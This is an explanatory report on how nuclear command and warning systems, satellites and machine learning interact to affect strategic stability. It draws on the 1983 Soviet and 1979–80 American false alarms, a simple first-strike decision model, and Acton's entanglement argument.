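# Nuclear weapons, AI and space as a linked system in strategic stability analysis

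## Strategic stability, and where satellites and AI enter a nuclear force

Strategic stability exists when nuclear powers have no incentive to strike first in a crisis and no incentive to build up their forces. The first condition is called crisis stability and the second arms race stability. Wan's *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) uses the term in this narrow sense, which Wan takes from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton. During the Cold War, discussion of stability centred on missiles, bombers, submarines and the treaties that limited them. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

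Satellites have served nuclear forces for more than half a century, and the armed forces that operate both are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI). Some analysts think nuclear weapons, AI and satellites now depend on one another so much that nobody can understand the danger by studying them separately. Others think this exaggerates the links.

Much of the argument about strategic stability concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that expects retaliation has little reason to attack, so nuclear powers hide part of their forces in submarines or on mobile launchers. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces to destroy them before they can be used. A state that acquires effective counterforce weapons weakens its opponent's second strike even if it never intends to fire them, because the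 opponent cannot be sure of that intention.

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if no order reaches them. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors, links, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe its requirement as "always/never". A presidential order must always get through, whatever the damage, and a weapon must never go off without one. These requirements conflict because every extra check against unauthorised launch could also fail and block a real order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that US NC3 consists of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in orbit.

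Most of these systems also support conventional missions, according to a US government audit cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). This mixing of nuclear and conventional systems is called entanglement, and it means that an attack on one may harm or seem to threaten the other. Entanglement is one possible cause of inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act affects the opponent in a way the attacker did not intend or foresee.

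### From a launch to a decision

A Russian missile fired at the United States serves as the example here because the US warning system is the best documented. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, reconstructed the sequence minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). His timeline is an expert's estimate, not an official schedule.

About one minute after a missile is launched, a satellite in the Space-Based Infrared System detects its hot exhaust. The system's orbits let it watch for launches worldwide. It immediately sends the data to warning teams at the Pentagon, at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

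*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted Strategic Command instruction from 2011, parts of which may since have changed. The instruction divides missile warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out from the launch's direction and origin whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States, and notification means telling the command centres. Operators can reduce missed launches by accepting more false reports, or the reverse, but according to the instruction the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Software does much of the sorting. According to Saltini and colleagues, a heat signature or trajectory that exceeds a preset threshold automatically generates an alert, and computers then calculate where each missile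 is going and when it will arrive.

By minute four the warning teams must state their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, staff locate the president over the next five minutes and connect whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then spends about a minute briefing the president on the threat and the response options.

Between minutes ten and fifteen, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. This matters because radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, so whatever fools one should not fool the other. US officials call the practice of requiring both "dual phenomenology". Saltini and colleagues say that the US system raises an alert only once two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. On Blair's timeline, though, the president is already on the phone before the radars have detected anything.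 The accounts are consistent only if that early call does not count as a confirmed alert.

The president, who has sole authority to order a launch, has until about minute seventeen to decide, then gives the order and proves their identity with a code. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this authority to President Harry Truman, who took control of nuclear use in August 1945. The National Security Council first wrote it into policy in 1948, and Pentagon guidance reaffirmed it in 2024. The launch order goes out by minute twenty, US land-based missiles leave their silos from minute twenty-two, and Russian warheads begin to land at about minute twenty-seven.

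That leaves roughly seven minutes for briefing and deliberation together. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the time for weighing options at two to three minutes at best. The figures probably differ because of how much of the briefing counts as deliberation.

The hurry comes from the choice to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start launching at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, so a president who waits still has a force to retaliate with. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive (2019), made a similar objection, that a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". According to a summary by the Congressional Research Service (2024), defenders of the option reply that having it is not destabilising,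 because the president is free to wait for better information.

*Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro 2024) lists assured communications and the detection of nuclear explosions alongside missile warning as jobs for satellites. Hardened communications satellites carry conferences and orders, and sensors aboard GPS and other satellites locate detonations. Orders can also travel by land lines, aircraft and very-low-frequency transmitters that reach submerged submarines. Early warning has fewer backups. Without the infrared satellites, the first reliable sign of attack on Blair's timeline would be the radar track at minute ten to fifteen, and locating the president would take up most of the seven minutes available for a decision.

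None of this applies exactly to other countries. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system as similarly old and sprawling, and the Chinese one as simpler and newer. They describe the Indian and Pakistani systems as concentrated near the political capitals, which raises worries about single points of failure.

### Three kinds of software

The term "AI" is too broad to describe what happens in that half hour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that nuclear operations have used automation and AI for decades, and distinguishes these from the "novel" AI that militaries may add next. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that people should judge particular military systems rather than AI in general. A program that sorts intelligence, one that nominates targets and one that steers a weapon each raise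 different problems.

Automation means having a machine perform a task, and published accounts of US warning systems mostly describe automation by fixed rules. For example, an engineer specifies that a signal above a certain strength triggers an alert. The rule may be bad, but anyone with access can read it and work out in advance what it will do.

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples until its outputs match the right answers well enough, rather than writing the rules themselves. Such programs can find patterns that no one could have specified by hand, but their errors are hard to predict when the input differs from the examples. Nuclear warning is a difficult application for them because there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers have to train them on data from tests, space launches, conventional missiles and simulations.

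Language models are machine learning systems that work on text. They are most likely to enter a nuclear crisis through documents such as intelligence summaries or lists of options. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who worked on military AI, considers this a more immediate risk than most people assume. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence analysis. He particularly worried that an analyst outside NC3 might use one without the president ever knowing. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without looking for its errors, increases the risk under time pressure, and it applies to fixed rules as well as language models.

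It is unclear how much machine learning NC3 systems use today. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration has begun. They point partly to OpenAI and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak support because those laboratories do research and do not run the command system. Their better evidence is a 2025 statement to Congress by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernising NC3 for processing data and supporting decisions. The statement declares an intention but does not establish that any such system is in service. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's sentence unless "directly" is meant in a narrow sense.

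### When striking first looks better than waiting

A very small model shows why warnings and vulnerable forces are dangerous in different ways. Suppose a state in a crisis puts the chance that its opponent will attack at *p*. If it strikes first it expects to lose L1, because some enemy weapons will survive and hit back. If it waits and the opponent attacks, it loses L2, which is larger. If it waits and nothing happens, it loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is then *p* × L2, and striking first looks better once

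*p* × L2 > L1, or equivalently *p* > L1/L2.

If L1 is 60 and L2 is 100, in any unit of damage, the threshold is 0.6. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50 percent expects to lose 50 by waiting and 60 by striking, so it waits.

If an enemy first strike would also cut the command links, surviving weapons would receive no orders, and the government could neither limit the damage nor negotiate an end to the war. L2 then rises to 200, and the threshold drops to 0.3. With the same 50 percent estimate, the government now expects to lose 100 by waiting and prefers to strike, even though the opponent's intentions have not changed. Strategists call this pressure "use it or lose it".

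Counterforce lowers L1. If a state learns to find its opponent's mobile missiles, fewer of them will survive to retaliate. Halving L1 to 30 while L2 stays at 100 also gives a threshold of 0.3. This is why Shanahan worries that AI able to locate mobile launchers or submerged submarines would increase the incentive to pre-empt. The state that can locate its opponent's forces can be tempted to strike first, while the state whose forces are no longer hidden becomes more afraid because its own L2 rises.

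A false warning leaves the threshold alone and raises *p*. Say that a government in a tense week puts the chance of attack at 5 percent, and that its satellites report an attack 90 percent of the time when one is under way and 5 percent of the time when none is. (These figures, like the losses, are invented for the arithmetic.) After a report, the chance of a real attack is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49.

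The government holds its fire when its command links are sound and the threshold is 0.6, but prefers to fire when the links are fragile and the threshold is 0.3. Neither the false alarm nor the fragile links alone would have changed its choice.

The same arithmetic shows the value of a second sensor. If a radar with the same error rates detects nothing, the estimate falls from 49 percent to about 9 percent, below either threshold. This holds only if the two sensors fail independently. If both feeds pass through one faulty program, the second reading may repeat the first mistake, and automation bias can lead tired officers to count it as confirmation.

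The model omits several factors. Leaders do not calculate like this, and many would accept a higher expected loss rather than start a nuclear war. Waiting also has value, since another ten minutes may show the alarm to be false. These two omissions make the real situation more stable than the model. Once missiles are in flight, launching can no longer prevent the attack, so the losses at stake differ from those of a strike before any launch. The opponent is also making a similar estimate, and whatever lowers one side's threshold gives the other side a reason to raise its own *p*, which makes the real situation less stable than the model.

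### The links, and the claim that they act together

The link between nuclear forces and space is the oldest and the best documented in official sources. The United States first moved parts of NC3 into orbit in the 1960s, and in the 1970s it began launching Defense Support Program satellites, the predecessors of today's infrared warning satellites. Hays and Mineiro explain that such satellites make tempting targets because each constellation has consisted of a few very capable and costly satellites that follow predictable paths and cannot currently be repaired in orbit. Losing them would shorten warning and weaken command, raising L2 in the model. In *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Arie makes the opposing argument that governments may leave such satellites alone because they know an attack invites severe retaliation,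 possibly nuclear.

AI can affect nuclear forces in two ways that people often confuse. It may process warnings or suggest options inside the command system, where its errors would mainly affect *p*. Or it may be used outside that system, in intelligence software that searches for an opponent's launchers, where it creates risk by working well. A promise to keep AI out of the launch decision would not address this second risk.

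AI and space can be linked without involving nuclear weapons. Analysts use machine learning to search satellite images, and Arie expects AI to improve both satellites and the ground systems that control them, though he describes prospects more than existing equipment. The link has nuclear importance when the images show missile launchers or when the satellite also serves nuclear command.

In the convergence framing, nuclear, AI and space risks interact strongly enough to need joint analysis and joint policy. This is a stronger claim than saying that each pair is linked, which would not by itself make the three a single system. Wan argues for something close to this stronger claim, and critics reply that the broad label hides more specific dangers. They disagree largely about coupling, meaning how much and how quickly a failure or attack in one system changes what happens in another.

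In the strong version, one side in a conventional war might blind a satellite that also watches for nuclear launches. The victim then has less warning time, so its threshold falls. The outage also looks like the opening move of a nuclear attack, so *p* rises. Software trained on data from the full set of satellites has to work with what is left, and misclassifies a harmless launch. Each step makes the next one worse. This scenario is coherent but hypothetical. Wan cites incidents that resemble single steps, including cyber operations that set off false missile alarms, but no case in which the whole sequence occurred.

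Hayes gives a more concrete reason to think coupling has tightened. He recalls that in the 1980s specialists were reassured by the loose connections between US regional commands, which would have weakened a local error before it reached the centre. The 2011 instruction describes the same infrared satellites and ground stations feeding both regional and national warning. Regional commanders have little time before a short-range missile lands, so they accept more false reports in exchange for speed, whereas national warning is supposed to be nearly free of them. Hayes fears that a regional error could now reach the top within minutes. He is relying on a single redacted document, however, and it also sets out checks meant to prevent this. The coupling he describes is between satellites and nuclear command, and does not depend on machine learning.

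Three questions help sort the cases that analysts cite for the stronger claim. The first is which links are present. A program that finds tanks in satellite photographs links AI to space, but it is not evidence about nuclear war until someone shows how it affects a nuclear force or a nuclear decision.

The next test is whether the danger would remain without AI, or without satellites. If an attack on a warning satellite would be just as alarming with fixed-rule software in place of AI, the case supports a claim about satellites and should not count towards one about nuclear weapons, AI and space as a linked system. The test can also show that a danger depends on the combination, as in the arithmetic above, where the false alarm and the fragile links were harmful only together.

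The last question is whether the evidence comes from events, experiments, official statements or argument alone. An event proves that something can happen, although the records are often incomplete and the people involved have reasons to slant their accounts. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually use volunteers or simulated commanders, whose mistakes have no real consequences. Official statements are better evidence of what a government wants others to believe than of what it has built. Analysts have to rely on argument more than in most fields because so much of NC3 is classified. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to piece together incomplete information.

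## The 1983 Soviet satellite false alarm and machine learning in missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly set off a nuclear war. He adds that it had nothing to do with machine learning. The software followed fixed rules, so the case links satellites to nuclear forces but not to AI in the modern sense. It still helps show what AI would change, because historians know a fair amount about the satellites, the software and the officer.

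### How the satellites looked for missiles

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that this gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do, and that satellites might extend the time to 30. The Oko satellites used infrared telescopes to look for the hot exhaust of rising missiles.

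*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that the sensors could detect a burning missile motor against the cold background of space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore had to view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a missile leaving its silo would soon appear against space. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in an elongated orbit, at altitudes between about 600 and 39,700 kilometres. It had the right view for only about six hours a day, so a continuous watch took at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, partly so that several could watch the same fields at once and sunlight or reflections off clouds would be less likely to blind them all.

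The system entered full service in 1982 with seven satellites. Of the first 13 launched, only seven had worked for more than 100 days. The Soviet military wanted the system to warn of a large attack from American silos, and deliberately excluded submarine-launched missiles from its scope.

Cosmos 1382 was the satellite on watch on the night of the alarm. Forden and his colleagues calculated that a line from it to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of intercontinental missiles, would have met the sun if extended into space. The satellite viewed the field at a grazing angle, which normally protected the sensor because sunlight reflected from the ground had to cross a great deal of air, which absorbed much of it. High clouds sit above most of that air. They usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite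 could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. Such a reflection would resemble a missile's exhaust to the sensor, and each new cloud that caught the light would look like another launch.

The alignment with the sun follows from geometry, but Forden and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the clouds is a guess. That guess fits what the Soviet Union did in 1984, when it stationed a warning satellite over the Atlantic to view the same missile fields from a different angle, so that a reflection could not interfere with both views at once. Podvig also reports a later finding that the software could not handle reflections of the sun properly.

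### What Petrov saw and did

Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

He had several reasons to doubt the alert. He expected the United States to start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. Operators separately monitoring the American missile fields told him they had detected nothing. He was also suspicious because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he was not sure a real one could have passed them all. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, no missiles had landed. Thirty years later, he said the odds that the alert was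 real had been 50-50.

Petrov doubted that an enemy would attack with only five missiles, a judgment that drew on knowledge that was not built into the warning software. The program tested whether a patch of light looked like rocket exhaust.

Accounts differ on what would have happened if Petrov had judged the alarm to be real. The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983, when NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, treats the story as a press invention built on a routine event. It relies on letters from Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who says that the satellites were still being tested and were not part of the chain that controlled nuclear forces. In this account, Petrov's post passed alarms to a main warning centre, which compared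 them with data from other sensors before anyone informed the leadership. The article also finds that Petrov's own story changed. In some interviews he said the rules forbade him to use the operators' observations, and in others he said those observations were decisive.

It is unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. According to the BBC, Petrov reported a fault to his superiors but not an attack. Forden and colleagues think the computers may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered its officers calling him for more information. If so, his superiors already had the alarm, and he was advising them not to believe it.

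Lata's claim that the satellites were still being tested conflicts with Podvig, who dates their entry into service to 1982. Lata's broader point is more convincing, because Podvig also concludes that the Soviet Union gave its warning system a rather limited role in nuclear operations, and Soviet planners relied mainly on retaliating after an attack had landed. There is good evidence that a satellite system reported an attack with its highest confidence and that an officer rejected the report, but it does not establish that he alone prevented a war.

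### American false alarms that began on the ground

The Soviet false alarm began when a satellite's sensor detected actual light, whereas the most serious American false alarms of the period began in NORAD's computers while satellites and radars detected no attack.

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live warning display, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure exactly. Press reports instead blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Within minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*,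 officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, traced the false alarms of June 1980 to a faulty chip in a communications device. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, worth 46 cents, randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to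 find the fault. It recurred, and the crews started their engines again.

Officers recognised the June data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and officers at different command posts were seeing data for different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to war, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thought officers might have gone further in their response if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if relations had been worse.

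Historians disagree about which of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with a report of 2,200 incoming missiles. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The memoir that recounts the call attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November, but the hour and the missile count, a figure containing only twos and zeros, fit June better.

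The repairs were mostly changes to procedure and layout. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, describes a separate site that NORAD built so that its staff would no longer test software on the live system. NORAD also changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled a warning. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had previously had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors.

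### How much an alarm proves

Warning officers routinely deal with false indications. In 1979 the US command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings that posed no threat, and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Four events in those two years reached the next level, a threat assessment conference of senior officers, and none reached the third level, which brings in the president.

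Even an excellent sensor produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that on a quiet day the chance of an attack is one in a million. Over a million such days the system would produce about 100 false alarms and detect about one attack, so any given alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. As a formula, with *q* for the chance of attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is

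(*q* × 0.99) / (*q* × 0.99 + (1 − *q*) × 0.0001).

In a severe crisis, *q*, the chance of an attack on a given day, might be one in 100. Over a million such days there would be 10,000 attacks. The system would detect 9,900 of them and still raise only 99 false alarms, so an alarm from the same equipment would then have a 99 percent chance of being real.

A second sensor of equal quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, changes the figures as follows.

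| What the sensors report | Quiet day (1 in 1,000,000) | Severe crisis (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm, with no second sensor | about 1% | about 99% |
| Both sensors give an alarm | about 99% | over 99.99% |
| One gives an alarm, the other detects nothing | about 0.01% | about 50% |

The bottom right figure is the most worrying because, in a severe crisis, a radar that detects nothing still leaves an even chance that the attack is real. A government whose fragile command links have lowered its threshold for firing to 30 percent would still prefer to launch. The lack of a radar detection also provides no evidence against an attack until the supposed missiles would have risen into the radar's view.

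The assumed rate of false alarms is generous. There were four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and the senators' report in October 1980, or about one every 160 days. If each conference counts as an alarm, and a real attack would almost always have led to one, the chance that a given conference was prompted by a real attack was about one in 6,000 on a quiet day and roughly 60 percent in a severe crisis.

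The number of missiles an alarm reports also affects how likely it is to be real. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would open with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually look small. In a crisis, seeing only five missiles would then lower the estimated probability of a real attack from 99 percent to about 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Petrov's reasoning was sound even though he did not know about the clouds over Montana.

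### How shared software can cancel the second sensor

Hart and Goldwater call confirmation by both infrared satellites and radar a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and the errors are unrelated, the probabilities multiply, and both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even a small connection between the errors makes joint false alarms much more common. If one satellite false alarm in 100 comes from a fault that also produces a false radar report, two alarms on a quiet day mean about a 49 percent chance of attack instead of 99 percent. If the share is one in ten, the chance is about 9 percent. If every false alarm affects both sensors, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 1 percent, the same as after one alarm.

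Sensor fusion software, which combines the satellite and radar feeds, can connect their errors in several ways. The simplest is a fault in equipment that both feeds pass through, as with the chip in June 1980. The software may also use a satellite report to choose where to point the radar and how faint an echo to accept. This helps it find real missiles, but the radar reading then depends partly on the satellite reading. If engineers train one program on both kinds of data, an error in the pattern it learns for an attack will affect how it interprets both.

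Fusion can also hide disagreement between sources. In 1980 officers could see that NORAD's processed figures showed an attack while the direct feeds from the sensors did not. A program that combined everything into one estimate, such as "attack, 93 percent", would have hidden this discrepancy, which was their most useful clue. Fusion is still useful because two weak signals together may reveal an attack that neither would reveal alone. But officers need separate access to the raw feeds, and a radar reading should not count as confirmation if the satellite data helped to produce it.

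### What machine learning would change

Horowitz sets out arguments on both sides and says that militaries have too little experience with AI in nuclear systems to settle the matter.

| Issue | Why AI could make warning more dangerous | Why AI could make it safer, or do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Engineers must train the program on simulated attacks, which raises the risk of hidden flaws | Militaries want systems that work, and test them strictly before use |
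| Interference | An adversary or a third party could hack the program or feed it false signals | Militaries increasingly know about these weaknesses, which makes them slower to adopt it |
| People | Governments might cut the number of watch officers, or officers might stop questioning the machine | Tired, angry or badly trained people also make mistakes, and training can reduce automation bias |
| Time | Leaders may come to rely on a fast answer that is wrong | Faster recognition of a launch leaves more time to think |

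Warning systems collect thousands of harmless detections a year, so engineers have far more real examples of harmless events than of attacks. Forden and colleagues noted that by 2000 Russia had gathered an "enviable database" of natural phenomena from its satellites. A machine-learning program trained on such records might well recognise sunlight on clouds and produce fewer false alarms than Oko's rules did. It would have been less likely to recognise the reflection in September 1983, because Oko had been in full service for little more than a year and the reflection depended on a rare alignment.

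All the training examples of attacks would be artificial. If a simulated attack appeared on the live system, as in November 1979, a program trained on such examples would probably classify it as real with great confidence, because it would match the training data better than a real attack might. A better classifier would not have prevented the June 1980 alarms either, because the chip corrupted messages after NORAD's computers had analysed the data. Machine learning could therefore plausibly have helped with only one of the three failures, the 1983 false alarm.

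Spoofing means feeding a sensor or program deceptive signals, perhaps to fake an attack or hide a real one. Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem in 1980, when they asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of meaningless data. Programs with fixed rules can also be fooled, but an attacker may find a weakness in a learned program that its designers never noticed.

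Automation bias has better evidence behind it than most of the other concerns. Horowitz cites experiments in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a monitoring task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events when the aid failed to point them out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. Warning officers would be in much the same position if a fusion program reported an attack while a radar detected nothing. The volunteers were not warning officers and no lives depended on their answers, but Horowitz also cites a military case. In 2003, crews of US Patriot air defence missiles trusted a faulty identification of friend and foe, and friendly forces were killed.

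The bomber crews of June 1980 are a poor example of this bias, because the controller who sent them out was following an order to react to any indication of attack. Petrov's instructions likewise told him to base his decision on the computer readouts. Both procedures required people to trust the machine, and training officers to be sceptical achieves little under such orders.

On Blair's timeline, faster recognition could save at most the three minutes between the satellite's detection and the warning teams' verdict. That would add substantially to the president's roughly seven minutes, but radar confirmation would come no sooner, because it depends on how high the missiles have climbed.

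Horowitz reconciles the two sides by arguing that each may be right at a different time. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it and automation bias is at its worst. After some failures they trust it too little, and may ignore a program that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He suggests that slightly too much distrust may even be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. His sequence describes many technologies reasonably well, but it depends on people learning from use, and warning officers get no practice with real attacks. They can find out how often a program raises false alarms, but they can't find out whether it would recognise a nuclear attack until one happens.

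### What is publicly known about AI in warning systems

There is little public evidence about machine learning in missile warning compared with the amount of debate about it. For the United States, the firmest evidence is still General Cotton's 2025 statement to Congress, which did not identify a warning system that uses machine learning. Horowitz, who served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes senior US officials as far from enthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system. Official pledges to keep humans in control do not rule out AI in warning, because a person can make the final decision using a program's output.

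The evidence for Russia and China is weaker. Podvig's history documents automated processing in the Soviet and Russian satellite system but gives no indication of machine learning. Horowitz discusses signs of Russian interest, but these concern uncrewed vehicles armed with nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, and Perimeter, a Soviet system for semi-automatic retaliation. Neither is evidence of AI in missile warning. For China, he cites only its stated position that AI should not control nuclear decisions and names no warning system that uses AI.

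Predictions about who will adopt machine learning in missile warning first are therefore speculation. Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to be more tempted by automation, and names Russia, North Korea and Pakistan as possible cases. He also argues that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may prefer algorithms, though he notes that their wish to keep personal control could instead lead them to avoid automation. The Soviet Union was an autocracy with an unreliable warning system, and according to Podvig, it responded by relying less on warning in its nuclear plans.

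## Satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

Faults, a misplaced test and probably sunlight on clouds caused the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. In a conventional war, however, an opponent might deliberately disable a warning satellite to gain an advantage in the fighting. The government that lost the satellite could not be sure that the damage to its nuclear warning was only a side effect.

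### What the satellites do in each kind of war

The United States built its infrared warning satellites to detect a Soviet nuclear attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Defense Support Program satellites used a mirror to focus the infrared light from a missile's exhaust onto an array of detectors. They were in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Sensors in highly elliptical orbits filled the gaps in coverage.

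An infrared detector senses a missile's heat but cannot show what warhead it carries, so the same satellites also detect conventional missiles. *Orbital Vigilance* (Stone, 2022), a paper from a US institute that promotes air and space power, describes how the satellites warn forces abroad as well as the homeland. Missile defences also use the satellites' data to direct their own sensors.

Protected communications satellites, chiefly the Advanced Extremely High Frequency series, carry presidential conferences and launch orders. Their signals are hard to jam, and their electronics can withstand the effects of nuclear explosions. Ships, aircraft and ground troops also use them in conventional operations, because ordinary satellite links are much easier to jam.

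Both kinds are therefore dual-use satellites, serving nuclear and conventional missions, and an opponent has good reasons to attack them in a conventional war. Acton's 2018 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, gives an example in which Russia is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe and US defences are intercepting them. Russia could get more missiles through by attacking the warning system that guides those defences. Attacking the communications satellites would cut commanders off from their units.

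Gallagher and Sankaran, in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, trace how the means to attack satellites have spread. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in low orbit with a missile. China and Russia have since developed weapons that can interfere with satellites at much higher altitudes, including those that provide nuclear warning. *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that no state has ever physically struck another state's satellite. Jamming and cyberattacks against satellite systems, however, are common.

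### Acton's entanglement argument

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that conventional attacks on dual-use systems could lead to nuclear war without either side intending it. He restated the premises a year later. Non-nuclear weapons are increasingly able to reach command and warning systems. The United States relies more on dual-use systems than it did, and has fewer backups because it cut costs after the Cold War. And the United States, Russia and China are all developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on such systems. (Public information is too thin to show whether Russia and China have also lost backups.)

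Acton therefore expects "incidental attacks," in which one side hits a dual-use system to weaken the other's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear operations. He describes three ways the victim might then escalate.

He calls the first "misinterpreted warning". In the European example, Russia attacks US warning systems to protect its conventional missiles. Officials in Washington conclude that Russia is preparing a limited nuclear strike on the United States, because the attack would also leave US defences struggling to intercept one.

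The damage-limitation window can cause escalation even if Washington understands the attack correctly. US strategy aims to reduce the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting some of the rest. Destroying missiles before launch requires satellites and other sensors that can find mobile launchers, and interception requires early warning. If China starts to destroy these systems during a conventional war, or if Washington fears that it will, US leaders may think they must act before they lose the ability to limit the damage.

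Crisis instability is the older idea, and Acton considers it the most likely route to escalation when the United States is the attacker. In this scenario, China or Russia takes US strikes on its radars or command links as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces and fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate.

The three mechanisms have different effects on the earlier model of whether to strike first or wait. In that model, *p* is the estimated chance of an enemy nuclear attack, L1 is the loss from striking first, and L2 is the loss from waiting and being hit.

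| Mechanism | Government most likely to react | What it fears | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted warning | United States | The attack prepares the way for a nuclear strike | *p* rises |
| Damage-limitation window | United States | It will soon be unable to find missiles or intercept warheads | L2 rises |
| Crisis instability | China or Russia | It will soon be unable to retaliate | L2 rises, and usually *p* as well |

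In the earlier example, *p* was 50 percent, L1 was 60 and L2 was 100, so the threshold was 0.6 and the government waited. If US leaders in that position expect losing their sensors to raise L2 to 130, the threshold falls to about 0.46 and striking looks better, even though their estimate of the enemy's intentions has not changed.

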